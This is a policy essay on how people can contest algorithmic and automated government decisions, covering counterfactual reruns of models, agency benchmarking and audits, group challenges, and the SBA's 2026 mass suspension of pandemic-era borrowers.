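Access to evidence depended on resources. Stewart reports that well-resourced litigants had access in all 85 of their resolved cases, while people with private lawyers won 1 of 8 cases without it. But in his appendix, government agencies had access in all 34 of their cases, and public-interest groups, unions and academics in 51 of 55. The figure of 85 seems to add the 34 and 51 and leave out the four cases without access, all of which failed. The appendix also gives 1 of 9 for private lawyers, not 1 of 8. Even so, the pattern fits Galanter's theory, since 9 of the 32 cases with the weakest representation had no access to evidence.

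### How much the numbers prove

The gap between 93% and 9% does not measure how much access to the evidence would help the next claimant. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove. Targets who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong may give up before a ruling, and the strength of a case may both persuade a judge to order disclosure and explain why the case wins. Stewart says the data cannot show causation.

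His coding adds to the problem. In borderline cases he recorded partial access if the target could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if the claims stayed general. That measures the quality of the case as well as access to evidence. He coded everything alone and recoded 50 cases two weeks later. The two rounds matched 94% of the time on access and 96% on outcome, which shows that he was consistent but not that a second person would have agreed.

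The number of lost cases without access is 10 in the main table, 12 in the table on explanations and 13 in the case list at the end. The success rate is below 10% whichever count is used. But three of the 13 were cases against Uber and Lyft that arbitration clauses kept out of court, and two were complaints on which the Federal Trade Commission took no action. Better evidence might have made no difference to those five. The text also names disputes with Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as failures despite access, but the list records no access in any of the three.

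The study's larger weakness for small targets is what it leaves out. It may miss administrative appeals, where most benefit claimants argue their cases, and it would not count a settlement that restored 900 dollars as a win. Among cases about government systems, which include visas and exam grades as well as benefits, targets with access won all 20 of their resolved cases, and targets without it won one of three. Many of these were lawsuits or inquiries about a whole system, so they show little about one person answering a letter by a deadline.

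The study is decent evidence that people who win have usually seen some of the case against them, but weak evidence of how many more would win if the law gave everyone that access. Stewart rests his proposal on fairness instead. In his view, a claim may fail because the evidence is against it, but not because the target could not get the evidence.

### Rerunning the decision

The remedy he proposes is a right to rerun the decision with changed inputs, which he calls counterfactual interrogation. Some institutions already offer a related kind of explanation, such as "you would have been approved if your income were $5,000 higher". There the institution chooses which fact to vary. Under Stewart's proposal the target chooses:

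1. An institution makes a decision against someone, and an algorithm played a material part in it. An advisory score counts.
2. The target asks for a test within 30 days.
3. The institution provides a test version of the model that made the decision. If it has not kept that model, the target gets the benefit of the doubt.
4. The target submits up to 50 altered versions of the record. Each test returns a score, a confidence interval and a ranking against other people, without revealing the model's workings or training data.
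5. If the results differ enough, the target can appeal. The institution must then justify the difference to an independent adjudicator.

The changes should be ones that ought not to matter, such as a different date format or another spelling of a name. Any one of four results would be grounds for an appeal:

- the outcome flips from refusal to approval, or the reverse;
- the person's ranking moves by more than 15 percentile points;
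- the ranking moves by more than five points when the person was within ten points of the cut-off;
- at least three changes produce effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination, such as lower scores for terms associated with age.

These figures are starting points. Stewart set the 15-point threshold above the normal variation in such systems, which he estimates at two to five points from informal testing.

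For fraud detection, Stewart would not allow targets direct access, because a fraudster could use it to learn what to avoid. A licensed representative would run the tests for the target after a delay, report the findings in general terms, and risk professional sanctions for misusing what they saw. Stewart's proposed tiers of access do not mention government benefits, tax or public contracts, so regulators would have to decide where an ordinary eligibility check ends and fraud detection begins.

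### A benefit risk score

Suppose a claimant named Rosa cleans offices and receives help with her rent. A machine-learning model gives her claim a fraud score of 0.78. The agency stops payment on claims that score above 0.70 after an official has looked at them. Rosa's representative gets access to the model and runs five versions of her record through it.

| Version of the record | Score |
|---|---|
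| Unchanged | 0.78 |
| Surname without its accent | 0.77 |
| Pay entered as one monthly sum instead of four weekly ones | 0.64 |
| Two recent changes of address removed | 0.61 |
| Second earner at her address removed | 0.48 |

The result for the unchanged record confirms that the agency kept the right model, and the accent makes no real difference. Stewart's rule is meant to catch results like the one for pay. The total is the same, but the new format takes Rosa below the cut-off, so the agency must explain why the format should matter.

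The addresses are a harder case. Rosa did move twice, and the agency may reply that people who move often are more likely to make false claims. She has learned what counted against her, and could argue that poor tenants move because landlords make them, but the test has not revealed a mistake. The second earner turns out to be the previous tenant. If Rosa can show a tenancy agreement or a letter from the landlord, the rerun proves that a wrong entry decided the case.

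In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (May 2026), Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König give a reason to think the pay result is weaker than it looks. Two descriptions of the same facts led to different outcomes, so at least one outcome is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. The score of 0.78 might be the right one. They prove a version of this for three common explanation techniques. Even if a person is right about what should matter, a conflict with the explanation shows only that the model errs somewhere near that person's case, and most models err somewhere. Their proof concerns explanations generated by an institution, but the reasoning carries over to Stewart's reruns. An appeal based on the pay format could therefore end with the agency repairing the model and still refusing Rosa's claim.

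They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. One is a wrong entry, such as the one about the previous tenant. If the model clears Rosa once the entry is corrected, the agency can keep its decision only by doubting the model it relied on.

Targets can also supply evidence that the model didn't use. A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts, and Rosa could produce a letter from her employer confirming her hours. The paper proves that decisions based on more information produce no more errors on average, as long as the decision-maker uses it optimally. In practice, somebody has to judge how much weight to give the letter, and Rosa has to persuade them.

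Their last kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training, and different choices produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the agency trains 20 such models, and 13 flag Rosa while seven do not. If her data justify a flag, seven models are wrong, and if they do not, 13 are. A model drawn at random from the 20 therefore has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about her. This holds only if her record is accurate and the agency has no good reason to prefer the model it used. Being wrong here means misjudging whether her data justify a high score, which is a separate question from whether she committed fraud. Still, the disagreement would be a strong argument against stopping her rent money on the score alone, and only the agency could realistically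 produce this evidence.

All of this works best when both sides want the right answer. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply the evidence, and who should mediate, when the two sides' interests conflict. Those interests often conflict in fraud cases, because a guilty claimant will also produce a letter from an employer, which the agency then has to check.

### Wrong matches and missed deadlines

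Rerunning a decision does little for someone caught by a wrong data match. Walter Barry could have rerun Michigan's system with the false warrant removed and found that he qualified, but nobody disputed that. He needed to see the warrant entry and have a way to prove it wrong. A rerun might expose a matching rule so loose that it treats two people with similar names as the same person, but for most bad matches, a copy of the record is easier to provide and more useful.

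Testing would work better against a badly coded rule. A breast cancer patient in Colorado could have lowered the income on her record, seen the refusal turn into an approval, and had good evidence that the computer was applying an income limit the law did not allow. But she would still have needed someone to tell her what the law said.

Time is a more general problem. Stewart expects the process to take days or weeks, compared with months or years for a lawsuit, but he does not propose that the institution delay the sanction until it is finished. A claimant with a week to answer may lose the payment before any test can happen, and in fraud cases the deliberate delay makes this worse. Even the 30-day reply period under the Privacy Act is tight. Someone who asks for a test on day 20 and waits a week for a representative has three days left to write the reply. Lawsuits are slower still, and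 Gilman points out that their remedies arrive years after the harm.

Many people would never ask for a test. To show that the scheme is affordable, Stewart compares it with credit reports in the United States, where about 200 million consumers file some 8 million disputes a year, or 4%. If the same share of the 49,000 honest claimants flagged in the earlier example asked for a test, about 2,000 would ask and 47,000 would not. The real share would probably be higher, because flagged claimants, unlike most people with a credit report, have just lost an income. But a right to a test on request would still mostly help people with the time and confidence to ask.

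To lower that barrier, Stewart proposes a standard set of 10 to 15 tests that would run automatically on request, a report in plain language, and publicly funded services to help with difficult cases. He admits that most people may still need professional help, as in American fair-housing testing, where trained testers pose as applicants to catch landlords who discriminate. Courts have also ordered some agencies to disclose their benefit formulas, which can help many claimants at once.

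### Whether targets would use it to cheat

An agency may object that 50 free tests would teach people how to avoid the next flag. Stewart replies that 50 tests are enough to discover that a name affects a score, but far too few to map a model with 10 to 50 interacting inputs. The tests would run apart from the live system, and the agency could watch for people pooling their results. He adds that fair-housing testing has operated since 1968 without the predicted wave of evasion.

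The housing comparison is weak. A fraudster who learns what a fraud model flags can change the next claim to avoid it, whereas an applicant who learns that a landlord discriminates against black tenants cannot use that knowledge to get away with anything. Stewart accepts this when he rules out direct access in fraud cases.

The limit of 50 tests also protects a learned model much better than it protects a simple rule. If an agency examines every refund above a secret amount between 0 and 10,000 dollars, anybody could find that amount to within 10 dollars in ten tests by trying 5,000, then 2,500 or 7,500, and halving the range each time. An agency with rules like that has a fair reason to refuse reruns.

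Institutions could also cheat, for example by making a model behave well during tests and discriminate in live use, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests and require logs showing that the tested and live versions work the same way.

He presents the representative's fee in his safeguard for fraud cases only as an advantage, because it would help deter fraudsters. The fee would also deter an honest claimant with 900 dollars at stake, unless the publicly funded services covered it.

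## The case for putting the duty to find errors on the institution

Stewart's right to rerun a decision depends on the target asking for it. Other scholars would instead require an agency to show that its system is sound before it stops anyone's payment, and to keep checking the system afterwards whether or not anyone complains.

### Who gets lost in the paperwork

Much of the support for this view comes from research on administrative burdens, which are the forms, deadlines and waiting that eligible people must get through to receive a benefit.

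People on SNAP, the American food assistance programme, must periodically prove that they still qualify. *Program Recertification Costs*, by Homonoff and Somerville, compares households by the date of their renewal interview. Those with later dates had less time to reschedule a missed interview before the deadline, and were over 20% less likely to renew. Households that failed to renew because of the date lost an average of $600 over the following year. Interview dates presumably have nothing to do with household income, so the deadline itself caused the loss.

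In the *SNAP Experiences Summary* (2025), a survey of adults aged 18 to 64 in families receiving SNAP, 13% had lost benefits within a year because of problems renewing on time. Of these, 40% said they had too little time after the notice and 32% said no notice came. Someone who never gets the letter cannot use a 30-day right of reply. Better letters may not solve this. In *Navigating Medicaid* (Myerson, Espeseth and Dague, 2025), over 20% of the addresses or phone numbers used were possibly wrong. Varying the written reminders made no difference to renewals, and adding a phone call raised them by one percentage point (four among members of Native American tribes).

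Indiana is the closest parallel to automated enforcement. In 2007 the state hired IBM to run its welfare services, and a website and call centres replaced meetings with local caseworkers. The system automated claims processing but was not a learned model. It had reached two-thirds of the counties when the state halted it in 2009, so *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) could compare those counties with the rest. After a year, enrolment had fallen by 15% in SNAP, 24% in cash aid for families with children and 4% in Medicaid. The new process mostly deterred less needy people from applying, but at renewal it pushed out needier people, who had lower incomes, less education and more disability. Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower four years after the state scrapped the system.

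In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied the closure of Social Security Administration field offices that help people apply for disability benefits. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10% but the number of recipients fell by 16%, so the closures kept out many people who would have qualified. The effect was largest for applicants with little education and moderately severe conditions. A survey summarised on the Digital Government Hub found that between 9% and 32% of low-wage workers had met such barriers in SNAP or Medicaid, with higher rates among those who were disabled or chronically ill.

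None of these studies measured appeals against a finding of fraud. People accused of fraud have a stronger motive to respond than people asked to fill in a renewal form, but their response is also harder to write. Still, people who lose food benefits because they missed an interview seem very unlikely to be able to test a fraud model statistically.

### Deciding a sample without the tool

Engstrom and Ho propose that an agency adopting an AI tool should go on deciding some of its cases the old way. They call this prospective benchmarking, and it works much like a clinical trial:

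1. The agency picks a random sample of new cases, which will therefore resemble the rest.
2. Staff decide the sampled cases without seeing the tool's output, and decide all other cases with it.
3. The agency compares the two sets of decisions for accuracy, bias and time spent.
4. It repeats the exercise, because both the model and the people it judges change.

The random draw matters. The Social Security Administration once tested a way of grouping similar disability cases by comparing offices that had volunteered to use it with offices that had refused, so any improvement could have come from keener managers in the volunteer offices rather than the method. Engstrom and Ho knew of no serious attempt at the Securities and Exchange Commission to compare the tool's flags on investment advisers with an investigator's own judgment, particularly for advisers the tool had not flagged.

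Suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 cases a year and introduces a machine-learning model to advise officials on which payments to stop. The agency randomly selects 2,000 cases for officials to decide without the model and another 2,000 from those decided with it. Engstrom and Ho don't specify who should carry out the comparison. In this example, experienced investigators re-examine every stopped payment in both groups without knowing which group it came from.

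| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Payments stopped | 80 | 120 |
| Rightly stopped | 72 | 84 |
| Wrongly stopped | 8 | 36 |

The agency could truthfully announce that the model found 12 more cases of fraud, but the model also led officials to wrongly stop 28 more payments. In samples of this size, the extra fraud cases could easily be due to chance, while the extra wrong stops almost certainly are not. Across the 98,000 cases decided with the model, the same rate would mean about 1,370 extra wrong stops a year. The agency can now raise the score at which a case gets flagged, give officials more time per file or withdraw the model, without waiting for a claimant to complain.

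The comparison also shows whether officials simply approve what the computer suggests. It lets an agency that bought its software and cannot inspect the code hold the supplier to a measured standard, and staff keep the skill of deciding cases unaided. Engstrom and Ho wrote about AI, but the method would work equally well for a data match or a fixed rule.

Engstrom and Ho admit that their proposal has several weaknesses. Staff who have worked with a tool may start to look only for the errors it is designed to catch, so their agreement with it proves little. They propose including people who did the job before the tool arrived, though such people will become scarce. Staff who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard on the sample, while those enthusiastic about the tool may put in less effort. They suggest having teams do the reviews, and add that a little overwork would be welcome if it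 uncovered errors that the tool misses. It remains an open question how large the sample should be and who decides to switch a tool off.

Congress or the president could require benchmarking, and courts could treat an unbenchmarked tool as arbitrary. Agencies could also benchmark their tools voluntarily, but Engstrom and Ho expect little from that because officials gain more from advertising a tool's successes than from looking for its failures.

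### Software as a public rule

Benchmarking starts when a tool goes into use. Some scholars would examine systems earlier through notice and comment, a procedure American agencies already follow for binding rules. The agency publishes a draft, invites objections from the public and answers the significant ones.

Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that some software is a rule in practice. Examiners of disability claims must use a program called eCAT, which leads them through five legal steps and produces the official explanation that judges later read. Two agencies have changed their software in ways that didn't need a learned model. The Social Security Administration once reconfigured eCAT, without changing the regulation, so that examiners could no longer inadvertently decide a case under one entry of the printed grid that the Supreme Court upheld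 in *Campbell*. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the "release" recommendation from its detention decision tool, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases.

Talbert would require public comment on a major change to software if officials use the software in decisions on benefits, liberty or other protected interests, it limits the lawful reasoning open to them across cases, and its output enters the record that courts review. Talbert would exempt smaller changes to screens or workflow.

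Engstrom and Ho would also ask for public comment more readily when a tool leaves officials little real discretion or shifts benefits between groups. They are warier about enforcement, where publication may help people evade detection. But they think the public has most to contribute on where to set the threshold for calling a case high-risk. A lower threshold catches more fraud but accuses more honest people, and engineers have no special competence to settle that question of values.

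Public comment would help small targets less than it seems. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, points out that large rulemakings attract thousands or even millions of comments, mostly form letters, and that agencies attend first to the parties who might sue. Ordinary people often do not know that a rule has been proposed. A learned model may also change after the comment period and before the agency uses it.

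### Making the agency's reasoning open to inspection

Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, traces these difficulties back to the first modern regulatory agency, which Congress created in 1887 to control the railways. Judges soon found that they could not follow the agency's economics, so they checked instead that it had kept a record, given reasons and followed procedure. Two later settlements, after the Depression and after the rise of computers and complex science, added more procedure of the same kind. Caputo thinks AI could produce a fourth settlement, because it might let judges and citizens question a huge record in plain language, and because auditors can test a model in ways they cannot test an official's mind.

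The proposal has three main parts. Each AI system an agency relies on would have a Model and System Dossier, a file recording its purpose, data, error rates for different populations, known failures, changes over time and the official responsible. The file would be part of the administrative record, so a challenger could use it in court. When an update materially changed the outcomes, the factors behind them or the groups affected, the agency would have to revise the file, give notice and explain the expected effect. A change as large as ACC's, from flagging 80% of claims to flagging half, would surely qualify in a live system. Finally, under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", judges would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had had its system independently audited.

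The strongest reason to make institutions responsible for finding errors is scale. One correction to software applies to every later case, as Citron pointed out, whereas a successful appeal against one biased official among thousands does little for anyone else. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact, so there are many systems to audit, but far fewer than there are decisions.

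Small targets still have reason to worry about the presumption. A challenger would have to identify a specific flaw in the software, such as a bias that the audit missed, rather than simply assert that it is unreliable. A benefit claimant would need a charity, a public lawyer or possibly an AI assistant to read the file, and without such help the scheme would favour the same parties as before. Caputo also says the idea depends on the cost of auditing growing more slowly than the complexity of the systems. Otherwise, the dossier will become one more layer of paperwork.

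### Challenges on behalf of many people

Group actions put pressure on the institution from outside. In the Arkansas case *Ledgerwood*, Medicaid recipients with disabilities challenged an algorithm that had replaced nurses' judgment in allocating hours of home care. The algorithm used fixed rules, not a learned model. The recipients' legal aid lawyer, Kevin De Liban, obtained it as a 21-page printout. The court stopped the state from using it because the state had failed to give notice of the change. Engstrom and Ho read the court's reliance on notice as a sign that neither judges nor litigants could assess the algorithm itself.

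A Dutch court went further in February 2020, when a human rights organisation and others challenged SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud. The government had not disclosed its risk model, so outsiders could not tell whether it had learned from data. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court held that the legislation behind SyRI did not fairly balance fraud detection against privacy. The ruling protected people who never knew that the system might select them.

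In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation and design from European universities and public institutions about such choices. Each expert sorted 40 cards listing ways to explain or contest a decision, then discussed the French family benefits agency's fraud algorithm, a machine-learning model, from the viewpoints of a fictional flagged claimant and the agency. The experts also explored a map of the academic literature.

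The experts thought individual challenges mainly help the person who brings them and rarely change a system. They considered collective challenges, such as class actions, better suited to contesting a pattern of decisions but underexplored in EU law. They also thought explanations and appeals would achieve nothing in some situations, for example when the agency built the system to impose sanctions or when its selection method singles out vulnerable people. One warned that an institution that opened itself properly to challenge would be "submerged by requests".

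Most of the experts in the study by Schmude and colleagues knew the courts well but knew little about alternatives such as mediation and ombudsmen, who are independent officials that investigate complaints about public bodies. An ombudsman typically costs the complainant nothing and can spot the same fault in many complaints, but can often only recommend a remedy. Schmude and colleagues advise institutions to guarantee such channels and to let the public debate a system's values while engineers are still designing it. Their sample was small, came partly through their own contacts and included no one in the role of a flagged claimant. The study is useful for seeing how specialists divide up the problem, but it is weak evidence of what works.

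### The person sanctioned today

An audit does not help someone whose rent money stopped this morning. In the hypothetical agency, officials would wrongly stop payments almost 700 more times if the comparison took six months, and publishing the results would not repay anyone. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites New York City's bias audits, which established that firms had followed a procedure but left remedies to other mechanisms. It also cites a study that describes Canada's federal AI register as offering visibility without contestability.

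Supporters can reply that the duty to find errors should include a duty to reopen past cases. Once the agency knows that its model misreads a type of record, it can search for everyone with that record and pay them back. This would matter a great deal after large failures such as Australia's Robodebt, Michigan's unemployment fraud system or the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Caputo is cautious because cancelling every decision made with a faulty system could overwhelm the agency and leave unaffected people uncertain about their own cases. He would often let the decisions stand while the system is repaired, but not necessarily when it has systematically refused eligible people.

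Engstrom and Ho would also let a claimant who wins in court have the tool corrected as well as receive the benefit. *Beyond Explanation* accepts that individual remedies cannot cure structural harm and presents rights to evidence as a complement to audits, which examine whole populations. Audits, in turn, cannot remedy individual harm, so hearings are still needed.

### Agencies that grade themselves

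*Due Process and Mass Adjudication* calls quality assurance, in which an agency reviews a sample of its own decisions, the leading academic answer to the limits of the hearings that *Goldberg* required. It also reports a rigorous test of quality assurance at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputed claims for veterans' benefits. People made all these decisions, without any automated findings.

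From 2002 to 2016, the Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly chose 5% of draft decisions for review by a team of its best lawyers, who told the judges about errors before the decisions went out. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) studied nearly 600,000 cases and found that these reviews had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. Meanwhile, the board told Congress that its decisions were 91% to 95% accurate. The veterans' court sent back nearly three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as error-free, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

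That last figure exaggerates the problem, because veterans presumably appeal the worst decisions. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, by two of the researchers, offers a better comparison. It reports that reviewers found defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate in the same decisions. The reviewers' accuracy figure helped the board with Congress, and counting errors strictly would have lowered that figure. GAO, the congressional auditor, later found that the board was also monitoring what happened to its decisions in court but had still not fully assessed why common errors occurred.

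This is the most serious objection to the approach, and benchmarking only partly answers it. Random selection was not enough in the veterans' programme, because the agency still defined what counted as an error. An agency should therefore publish the results of both groups, let outsiders check a share of the cases and compare its error rate with the rate at which courts and tribunals reverse its decisions. Engstrom and Ho suggest an oversight board that could include academics and disability groups, but concede that it might lack information about how the tools perform. Caputo would add outside government auditors and a central office for high-impact systems. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) finds that there are still comparatively few independent evaluations of working systems in welfare and public employment, and adds one based on five years of an employment agency's decisions.

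### Harm hidden in an average

Even an honest, independent audit can miss harm to one group. Suppose that 200 people in each of the invented agency's samples work irregular hours. Officials wrongly stopped one of their payments without the model and 20 with it. For the other 1,800 people, the number rose from 7 to 16. Overall, officials using the model wrongly stopped 1.8% of payments, which few managers would worry about, but the rate was 10% for people with irregular hours and 0.9% for everyone else.

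Breaking the results down by group, as Caputo's dossier would require, may miss errors affecting small groups because random samples contain few of their members. A group that makes up 1% of claimants would supply about 20 people to each sample. If officials using the model wrongly stopped one in ten of that group's payments, there would be a 12% chance of finding no error among those 20. The agency would have to sample such groups more heavily, which it can do only if it knows who belongs to them.

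An agency often does not know which groups to compare, or has not thought of the affected group at all. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) uses an unsupervised tool, which looks for clusters of people without being told in advance which groups to compare. Like a flag on a claimant, a cluster with a high error rate is only a lead, and agency staff still have to find out what its members have in common.

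## Must the sanction wait? Suspension and debarment

An audit takes months, but a suspension takes effect the day an official signs it. The official does not have to prove wrongdoing first, because the law treats suspension as a protective measure. In 2026 the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small companies and helps them win federal contracts, used this power against hundreds of thousands of people who had borrowed during the pandemic. Could it have waited for their responses before suspending them?

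### From suspicion to appeal

Two sets of federal rules govern suspension. Part 180 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers loans, grants and other assistance, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation covers contracts. The main steps are similar, and an exclusion under either set applies under both. Burkhart, Fuentes and McAdams (2026), in *Understanding the Nonprocurement Suspension Process*, explain the procedure for loans and grants, which runs as follows:

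1. An official finds an indictment, or "adequate evidence" of fraud or another serious offence, and decides that the public interest requires immediate action.
2. The suspension takes effect at once across the whole federal government. The target's name goes on SAM.gov, a public website that state governments and private companies also consult.
3. The agency promptly sends a notice giving the facts behind the suspension.
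4. The target has 30 days from receiving the notice to reply, usually in writing.
5. If the reply raises a genuine dispute about important facts, the official may hold a further meeting to resolve it.
6. The official confirms or lifts the suspension within 45 days of the record closing.
7. The target can appeal if the agency's rules allow it. At the SBA, a target has 30 days to ask the agency's Office of Hearings and Appeals for a review. The office can reverse the decision only if it finds a clear error or an arbitrary decision.

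A suspension generally ends after 12 months unless the agency starts debarment proceedings, in which case it lasts until they finish. Someone who replies on the last day waits 75 days for a first decision if the official uses all the time allowed, and an appeal takes further time.

Adequate evidence means enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. Debarment requires more, since the agency must show that the misconduct probably occurred. Before suspending anyone under part 180, the official should consider how much information there is, how credible it is and whether anything corroborates the important allegations. A flag alone from the invented benefit system, which was right one time in four, ought to fail that test. A flag on a borrower who claimed 30 employees would pass easily if tax records showed that the business had never paid wages.

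Part 180 gives no guidance on the burden of proof in suspensions, according to Burkhart and colleagues. In practice much of the burden falls on the target, whose reply must contain specific facts, supported by documents or sworn statements, that contradict the notice. A general denial does not count. Targets often ask for the agency's record and for more time, but the agency need not grant an extension.

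Replying also carries risks. The target must list its affiliates, any earlier exclusions and related court cases, and the agency can take further action if the target leaves something out. A careless sentence could also attract a prosecutor's interest. Burkhart and colleagues, who are lawyers at Holland & Knight, say qualified counsel is essential for anyone who relies on federal money. Lawyers benefit from this advice, but it is probably right. Someone who borrowed 20,000 dollars to keep a hair salon open in 2020 is unlikely to hire a lawyer.

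### The campaign against pandemic borrowers

The SBA ran two large loan programmes during the pandemic. The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) helped businesses pay their staff and overheads, and the government forgave the loans of borrowers who met its conditions. Economic Injury Disaster Loans went to businesses in difficulty. Both programmes put speed first, and PPP required no collateral or guarantees. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *What we know about claims of SBA fraud in Minnesota* (2026) cites the SBA inspector general's estimate that at least 17% of the money potentially went to fraudsters. One Minnesotan went to prison after he falsely claimed to run a business with 30 employees, received $841,000 and bought a motorcycle.

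The suspensions began in Minnesota. On 1 January 2026 the SBA's administrator, Kelly Loeffler, announced on X that the agency was suspending 6,900 borrowers there, who had received 7,900 loans worth about $400 million. Hughes (2026) reported in *Small Business Administration bans thousands of Minnesota borrowers over suspected pandemic-era fraud* that the SBA had identified them in a review over the previous week. An influencer's viral video about fraud in Minnesota had appeared on 26 December. Nobody had announced charges against the borrowers.

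A week is very little time to examine 7,900 loans. Spending an hour on each would take about 200 people a 40-hour week. The SBA had already alleged over $430 million in fraudulent PPP loans in Minnesota on 23 December, so its staff may have started from an existing list. That would explain the speed, but a quick review of earlier flags would add little to the evidence behind them.

In February the agency suspended 111,620 borrowers in California, and by mid-July it had added Maine, Ohio and Wisconsin. The table shows the SBA's figures for each state and the national figures officials gave in September. The last column is the suspected sum divided by the number of borrowers.

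| Announced in 2026 | Place | Borrowers | Suspected fraud | Average per borrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Minnesota | 6,900 | $400 million | $58,000 |
| February | California | 111,620 | $8.6 billion | $77,000 |
| By mid-July | Maine | 1,500 | $93 million | $62,000 |
| 4 June | Ohio | 27,486 | $1.1 billion | $40,000 |
| 8 July | Wisconsin | 7,800 | $375 million | $48,000 |
| 14 September | 45 states and territories | About 870,000 | $39 billion | $45,000 |

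The averages suggest that most of these targets were small. The two programmes made about 15.8 million loans averaging roughly $74,000 each, so the typical suspended borrower had received less than the typical loan.

Few of the suspensions came with criminal charges. When the SBA announced the Ohio suspensions, its news release cited four people from the state whom prosecutors had charged (SBA, 2026). *87萬人、390億美元！* (2026), in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily, reports that in September the Justice Department announced cases against more than 160 defendants, with potential losses of about $245 million. Even if every defendant were also a suspended borrower, that would be about one in 5,400 of those suspended. Prosecutors can handle only a limited number of cases, so the low figure does not mean that the others were innocent. But for nearly all of them, the suspension was the only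 proceeding in which anyone might test the accusation.

When Vice President JD Vance announced the September suspensions in Missouri, reporters asked how many of the borrowers had been convicted and how much money the government had recovered. He gave no figures, according to IANS's *US suspends 870,000 borrowers over suspected fraud* (2026). He conceded that "mistakes sometimes happen" and said that people who thought the agency had wrongly flagged them could appeal. He defended the ban as a way to prevent future losses, but Loeffler's language was closer to punishment. She told those who had stolen from the programme "we know who you are", although the agency had suspended people on suspicion.

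By late September the SBA had also referred more than $200 billion in suspected pandemic fraud to the Internal Revenue Service, according to an SBA announcement in the Moorefield Examiner's *SBA Referral Leads IRS to Investigate Tax Liabilities* (2026). An error in the SBA's list could carry over into a tax investigation, and the borrower would have to respond to it at both agencies.

### What the flags rested on

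Palantir, a data analytics company, supplied the SBA with software during the campaign, but the contract came too late for AI supplied under it to have picked out the suspended Minnesota borrowers. The SBA signed the $300,000 contract for a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp" a few days after announcing those suspensions, as FedScoop's *SBA turns to Palantir after Minnesota fraud allegations spark national probe* reported. The pilot was due to end on 4 April.

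The pilot was under way when the SBA suspended the California borrowers. When it announced the suspensions, the SBA mentioned its partnership with Palantir as a way to expand the national investigation, but did not say that the software had selected anybody. It made the arrangement permanent on 14 July. The SBA said the software would use "advanced technology and artificial intelligence" to find leads, flag anomalies and identify signs of coordinated schemes. Such software can combine learned models with ordinary database searches, and finding a lead is different from deciding to suspend someone.

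Many of the flags predate these events. Between the California and Ohio announcements, the SBA sent 562,000 loans worth $22.2 billion to the Treasury for collection and said it had flagged them for suspected fraud under the previous administration. Fewer than 1,000 of the borrowers, or less than 0.2%, had been under investigation by the agency's inspector general. Some of these borrowers may be among the 870,000 suspended in September, but the agency has not published a breakdown. On this evidence, none of the borrower suspensions counts as an AI finding in the strict sense, though later ones may have involved the software.

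Fraud was far more common in these programmes than in the invented benefit system, so a much larger share of flags is likely to be right. If 17% of pandemic loans were fraudulent and the invented system screened them, about 77% of its flags would be correct. If the other 23% were wrong, that would still be about 200,000 of the 870,000 people. The real error rate could be lower. The invented system would flag almost 18% of loans, whereas the SBA flagged nearly 5% of those in Minnesota, which suggests that it used a stricter filter. The 17% is also a share of the money and may not match the share of borrowers. The agency could replace this estimate with its own figure.

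The Justice Department already asks private parties for that kind of evidence. Anyone who finds fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the proceeds, and some people do this by searching public PPP data. In April 2026 the department invited these data miners to explain "why and how their data signals reliably correlate to fraud", according to Goodwin's *SBA Analytics Initiative May Accelerate Pandemic-Era Relief Fraud Enforcement*. The SBA should provide the same explanation for its own list.

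### Notices, replies and reversals

Part 180 requires that each suspended borrower receive a notice stating the reasons for the suspension, its length and its scope. The SBA did not describe these notices in its announcements, so it is unclear whether borrowers received a specific accusation, such as a payroll figure that did not match tax records, or a standard paragraph about suspected fraud. Borrowers have to reply with specific facts, which is much harder if the accusation is general. Frost Law, a law firm, has advertised to borrowers who received no proper notice before the SBA moved their debts to the Treasury, but an advertisement is poor evidence, and this one concerns debt collection, not suspension.

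The scope of the suspensions is also unclear. The SBA said suspended borrowers could not get new small business or disaster loans or take part in its contracting programme. CBS News' *Vance announces about 870,000 people suspected of defrauding COVID-era programs barred* (2026) described a bar on any future federal loan. If the agency used the ordinary procedure, the exclusion applies across all federal agencies and the borrowers' names should be on SAM.gov, where a bank or a customer might find them.

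As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a reversed suspension, a named borrower whom the SBA suspended by mistake, or a lawsuit over the borrower suspensions. This is remarkable for an action against about 870,000 people, and it is some evidence, though weak, that the list is accurate. A borrower who is not looking for a new loan loses little immediately, may have closed the business years ago, and may not know about the suspension. For many of these one-shotters, a lawyer would cost more than the right to apply for another loan is worth.

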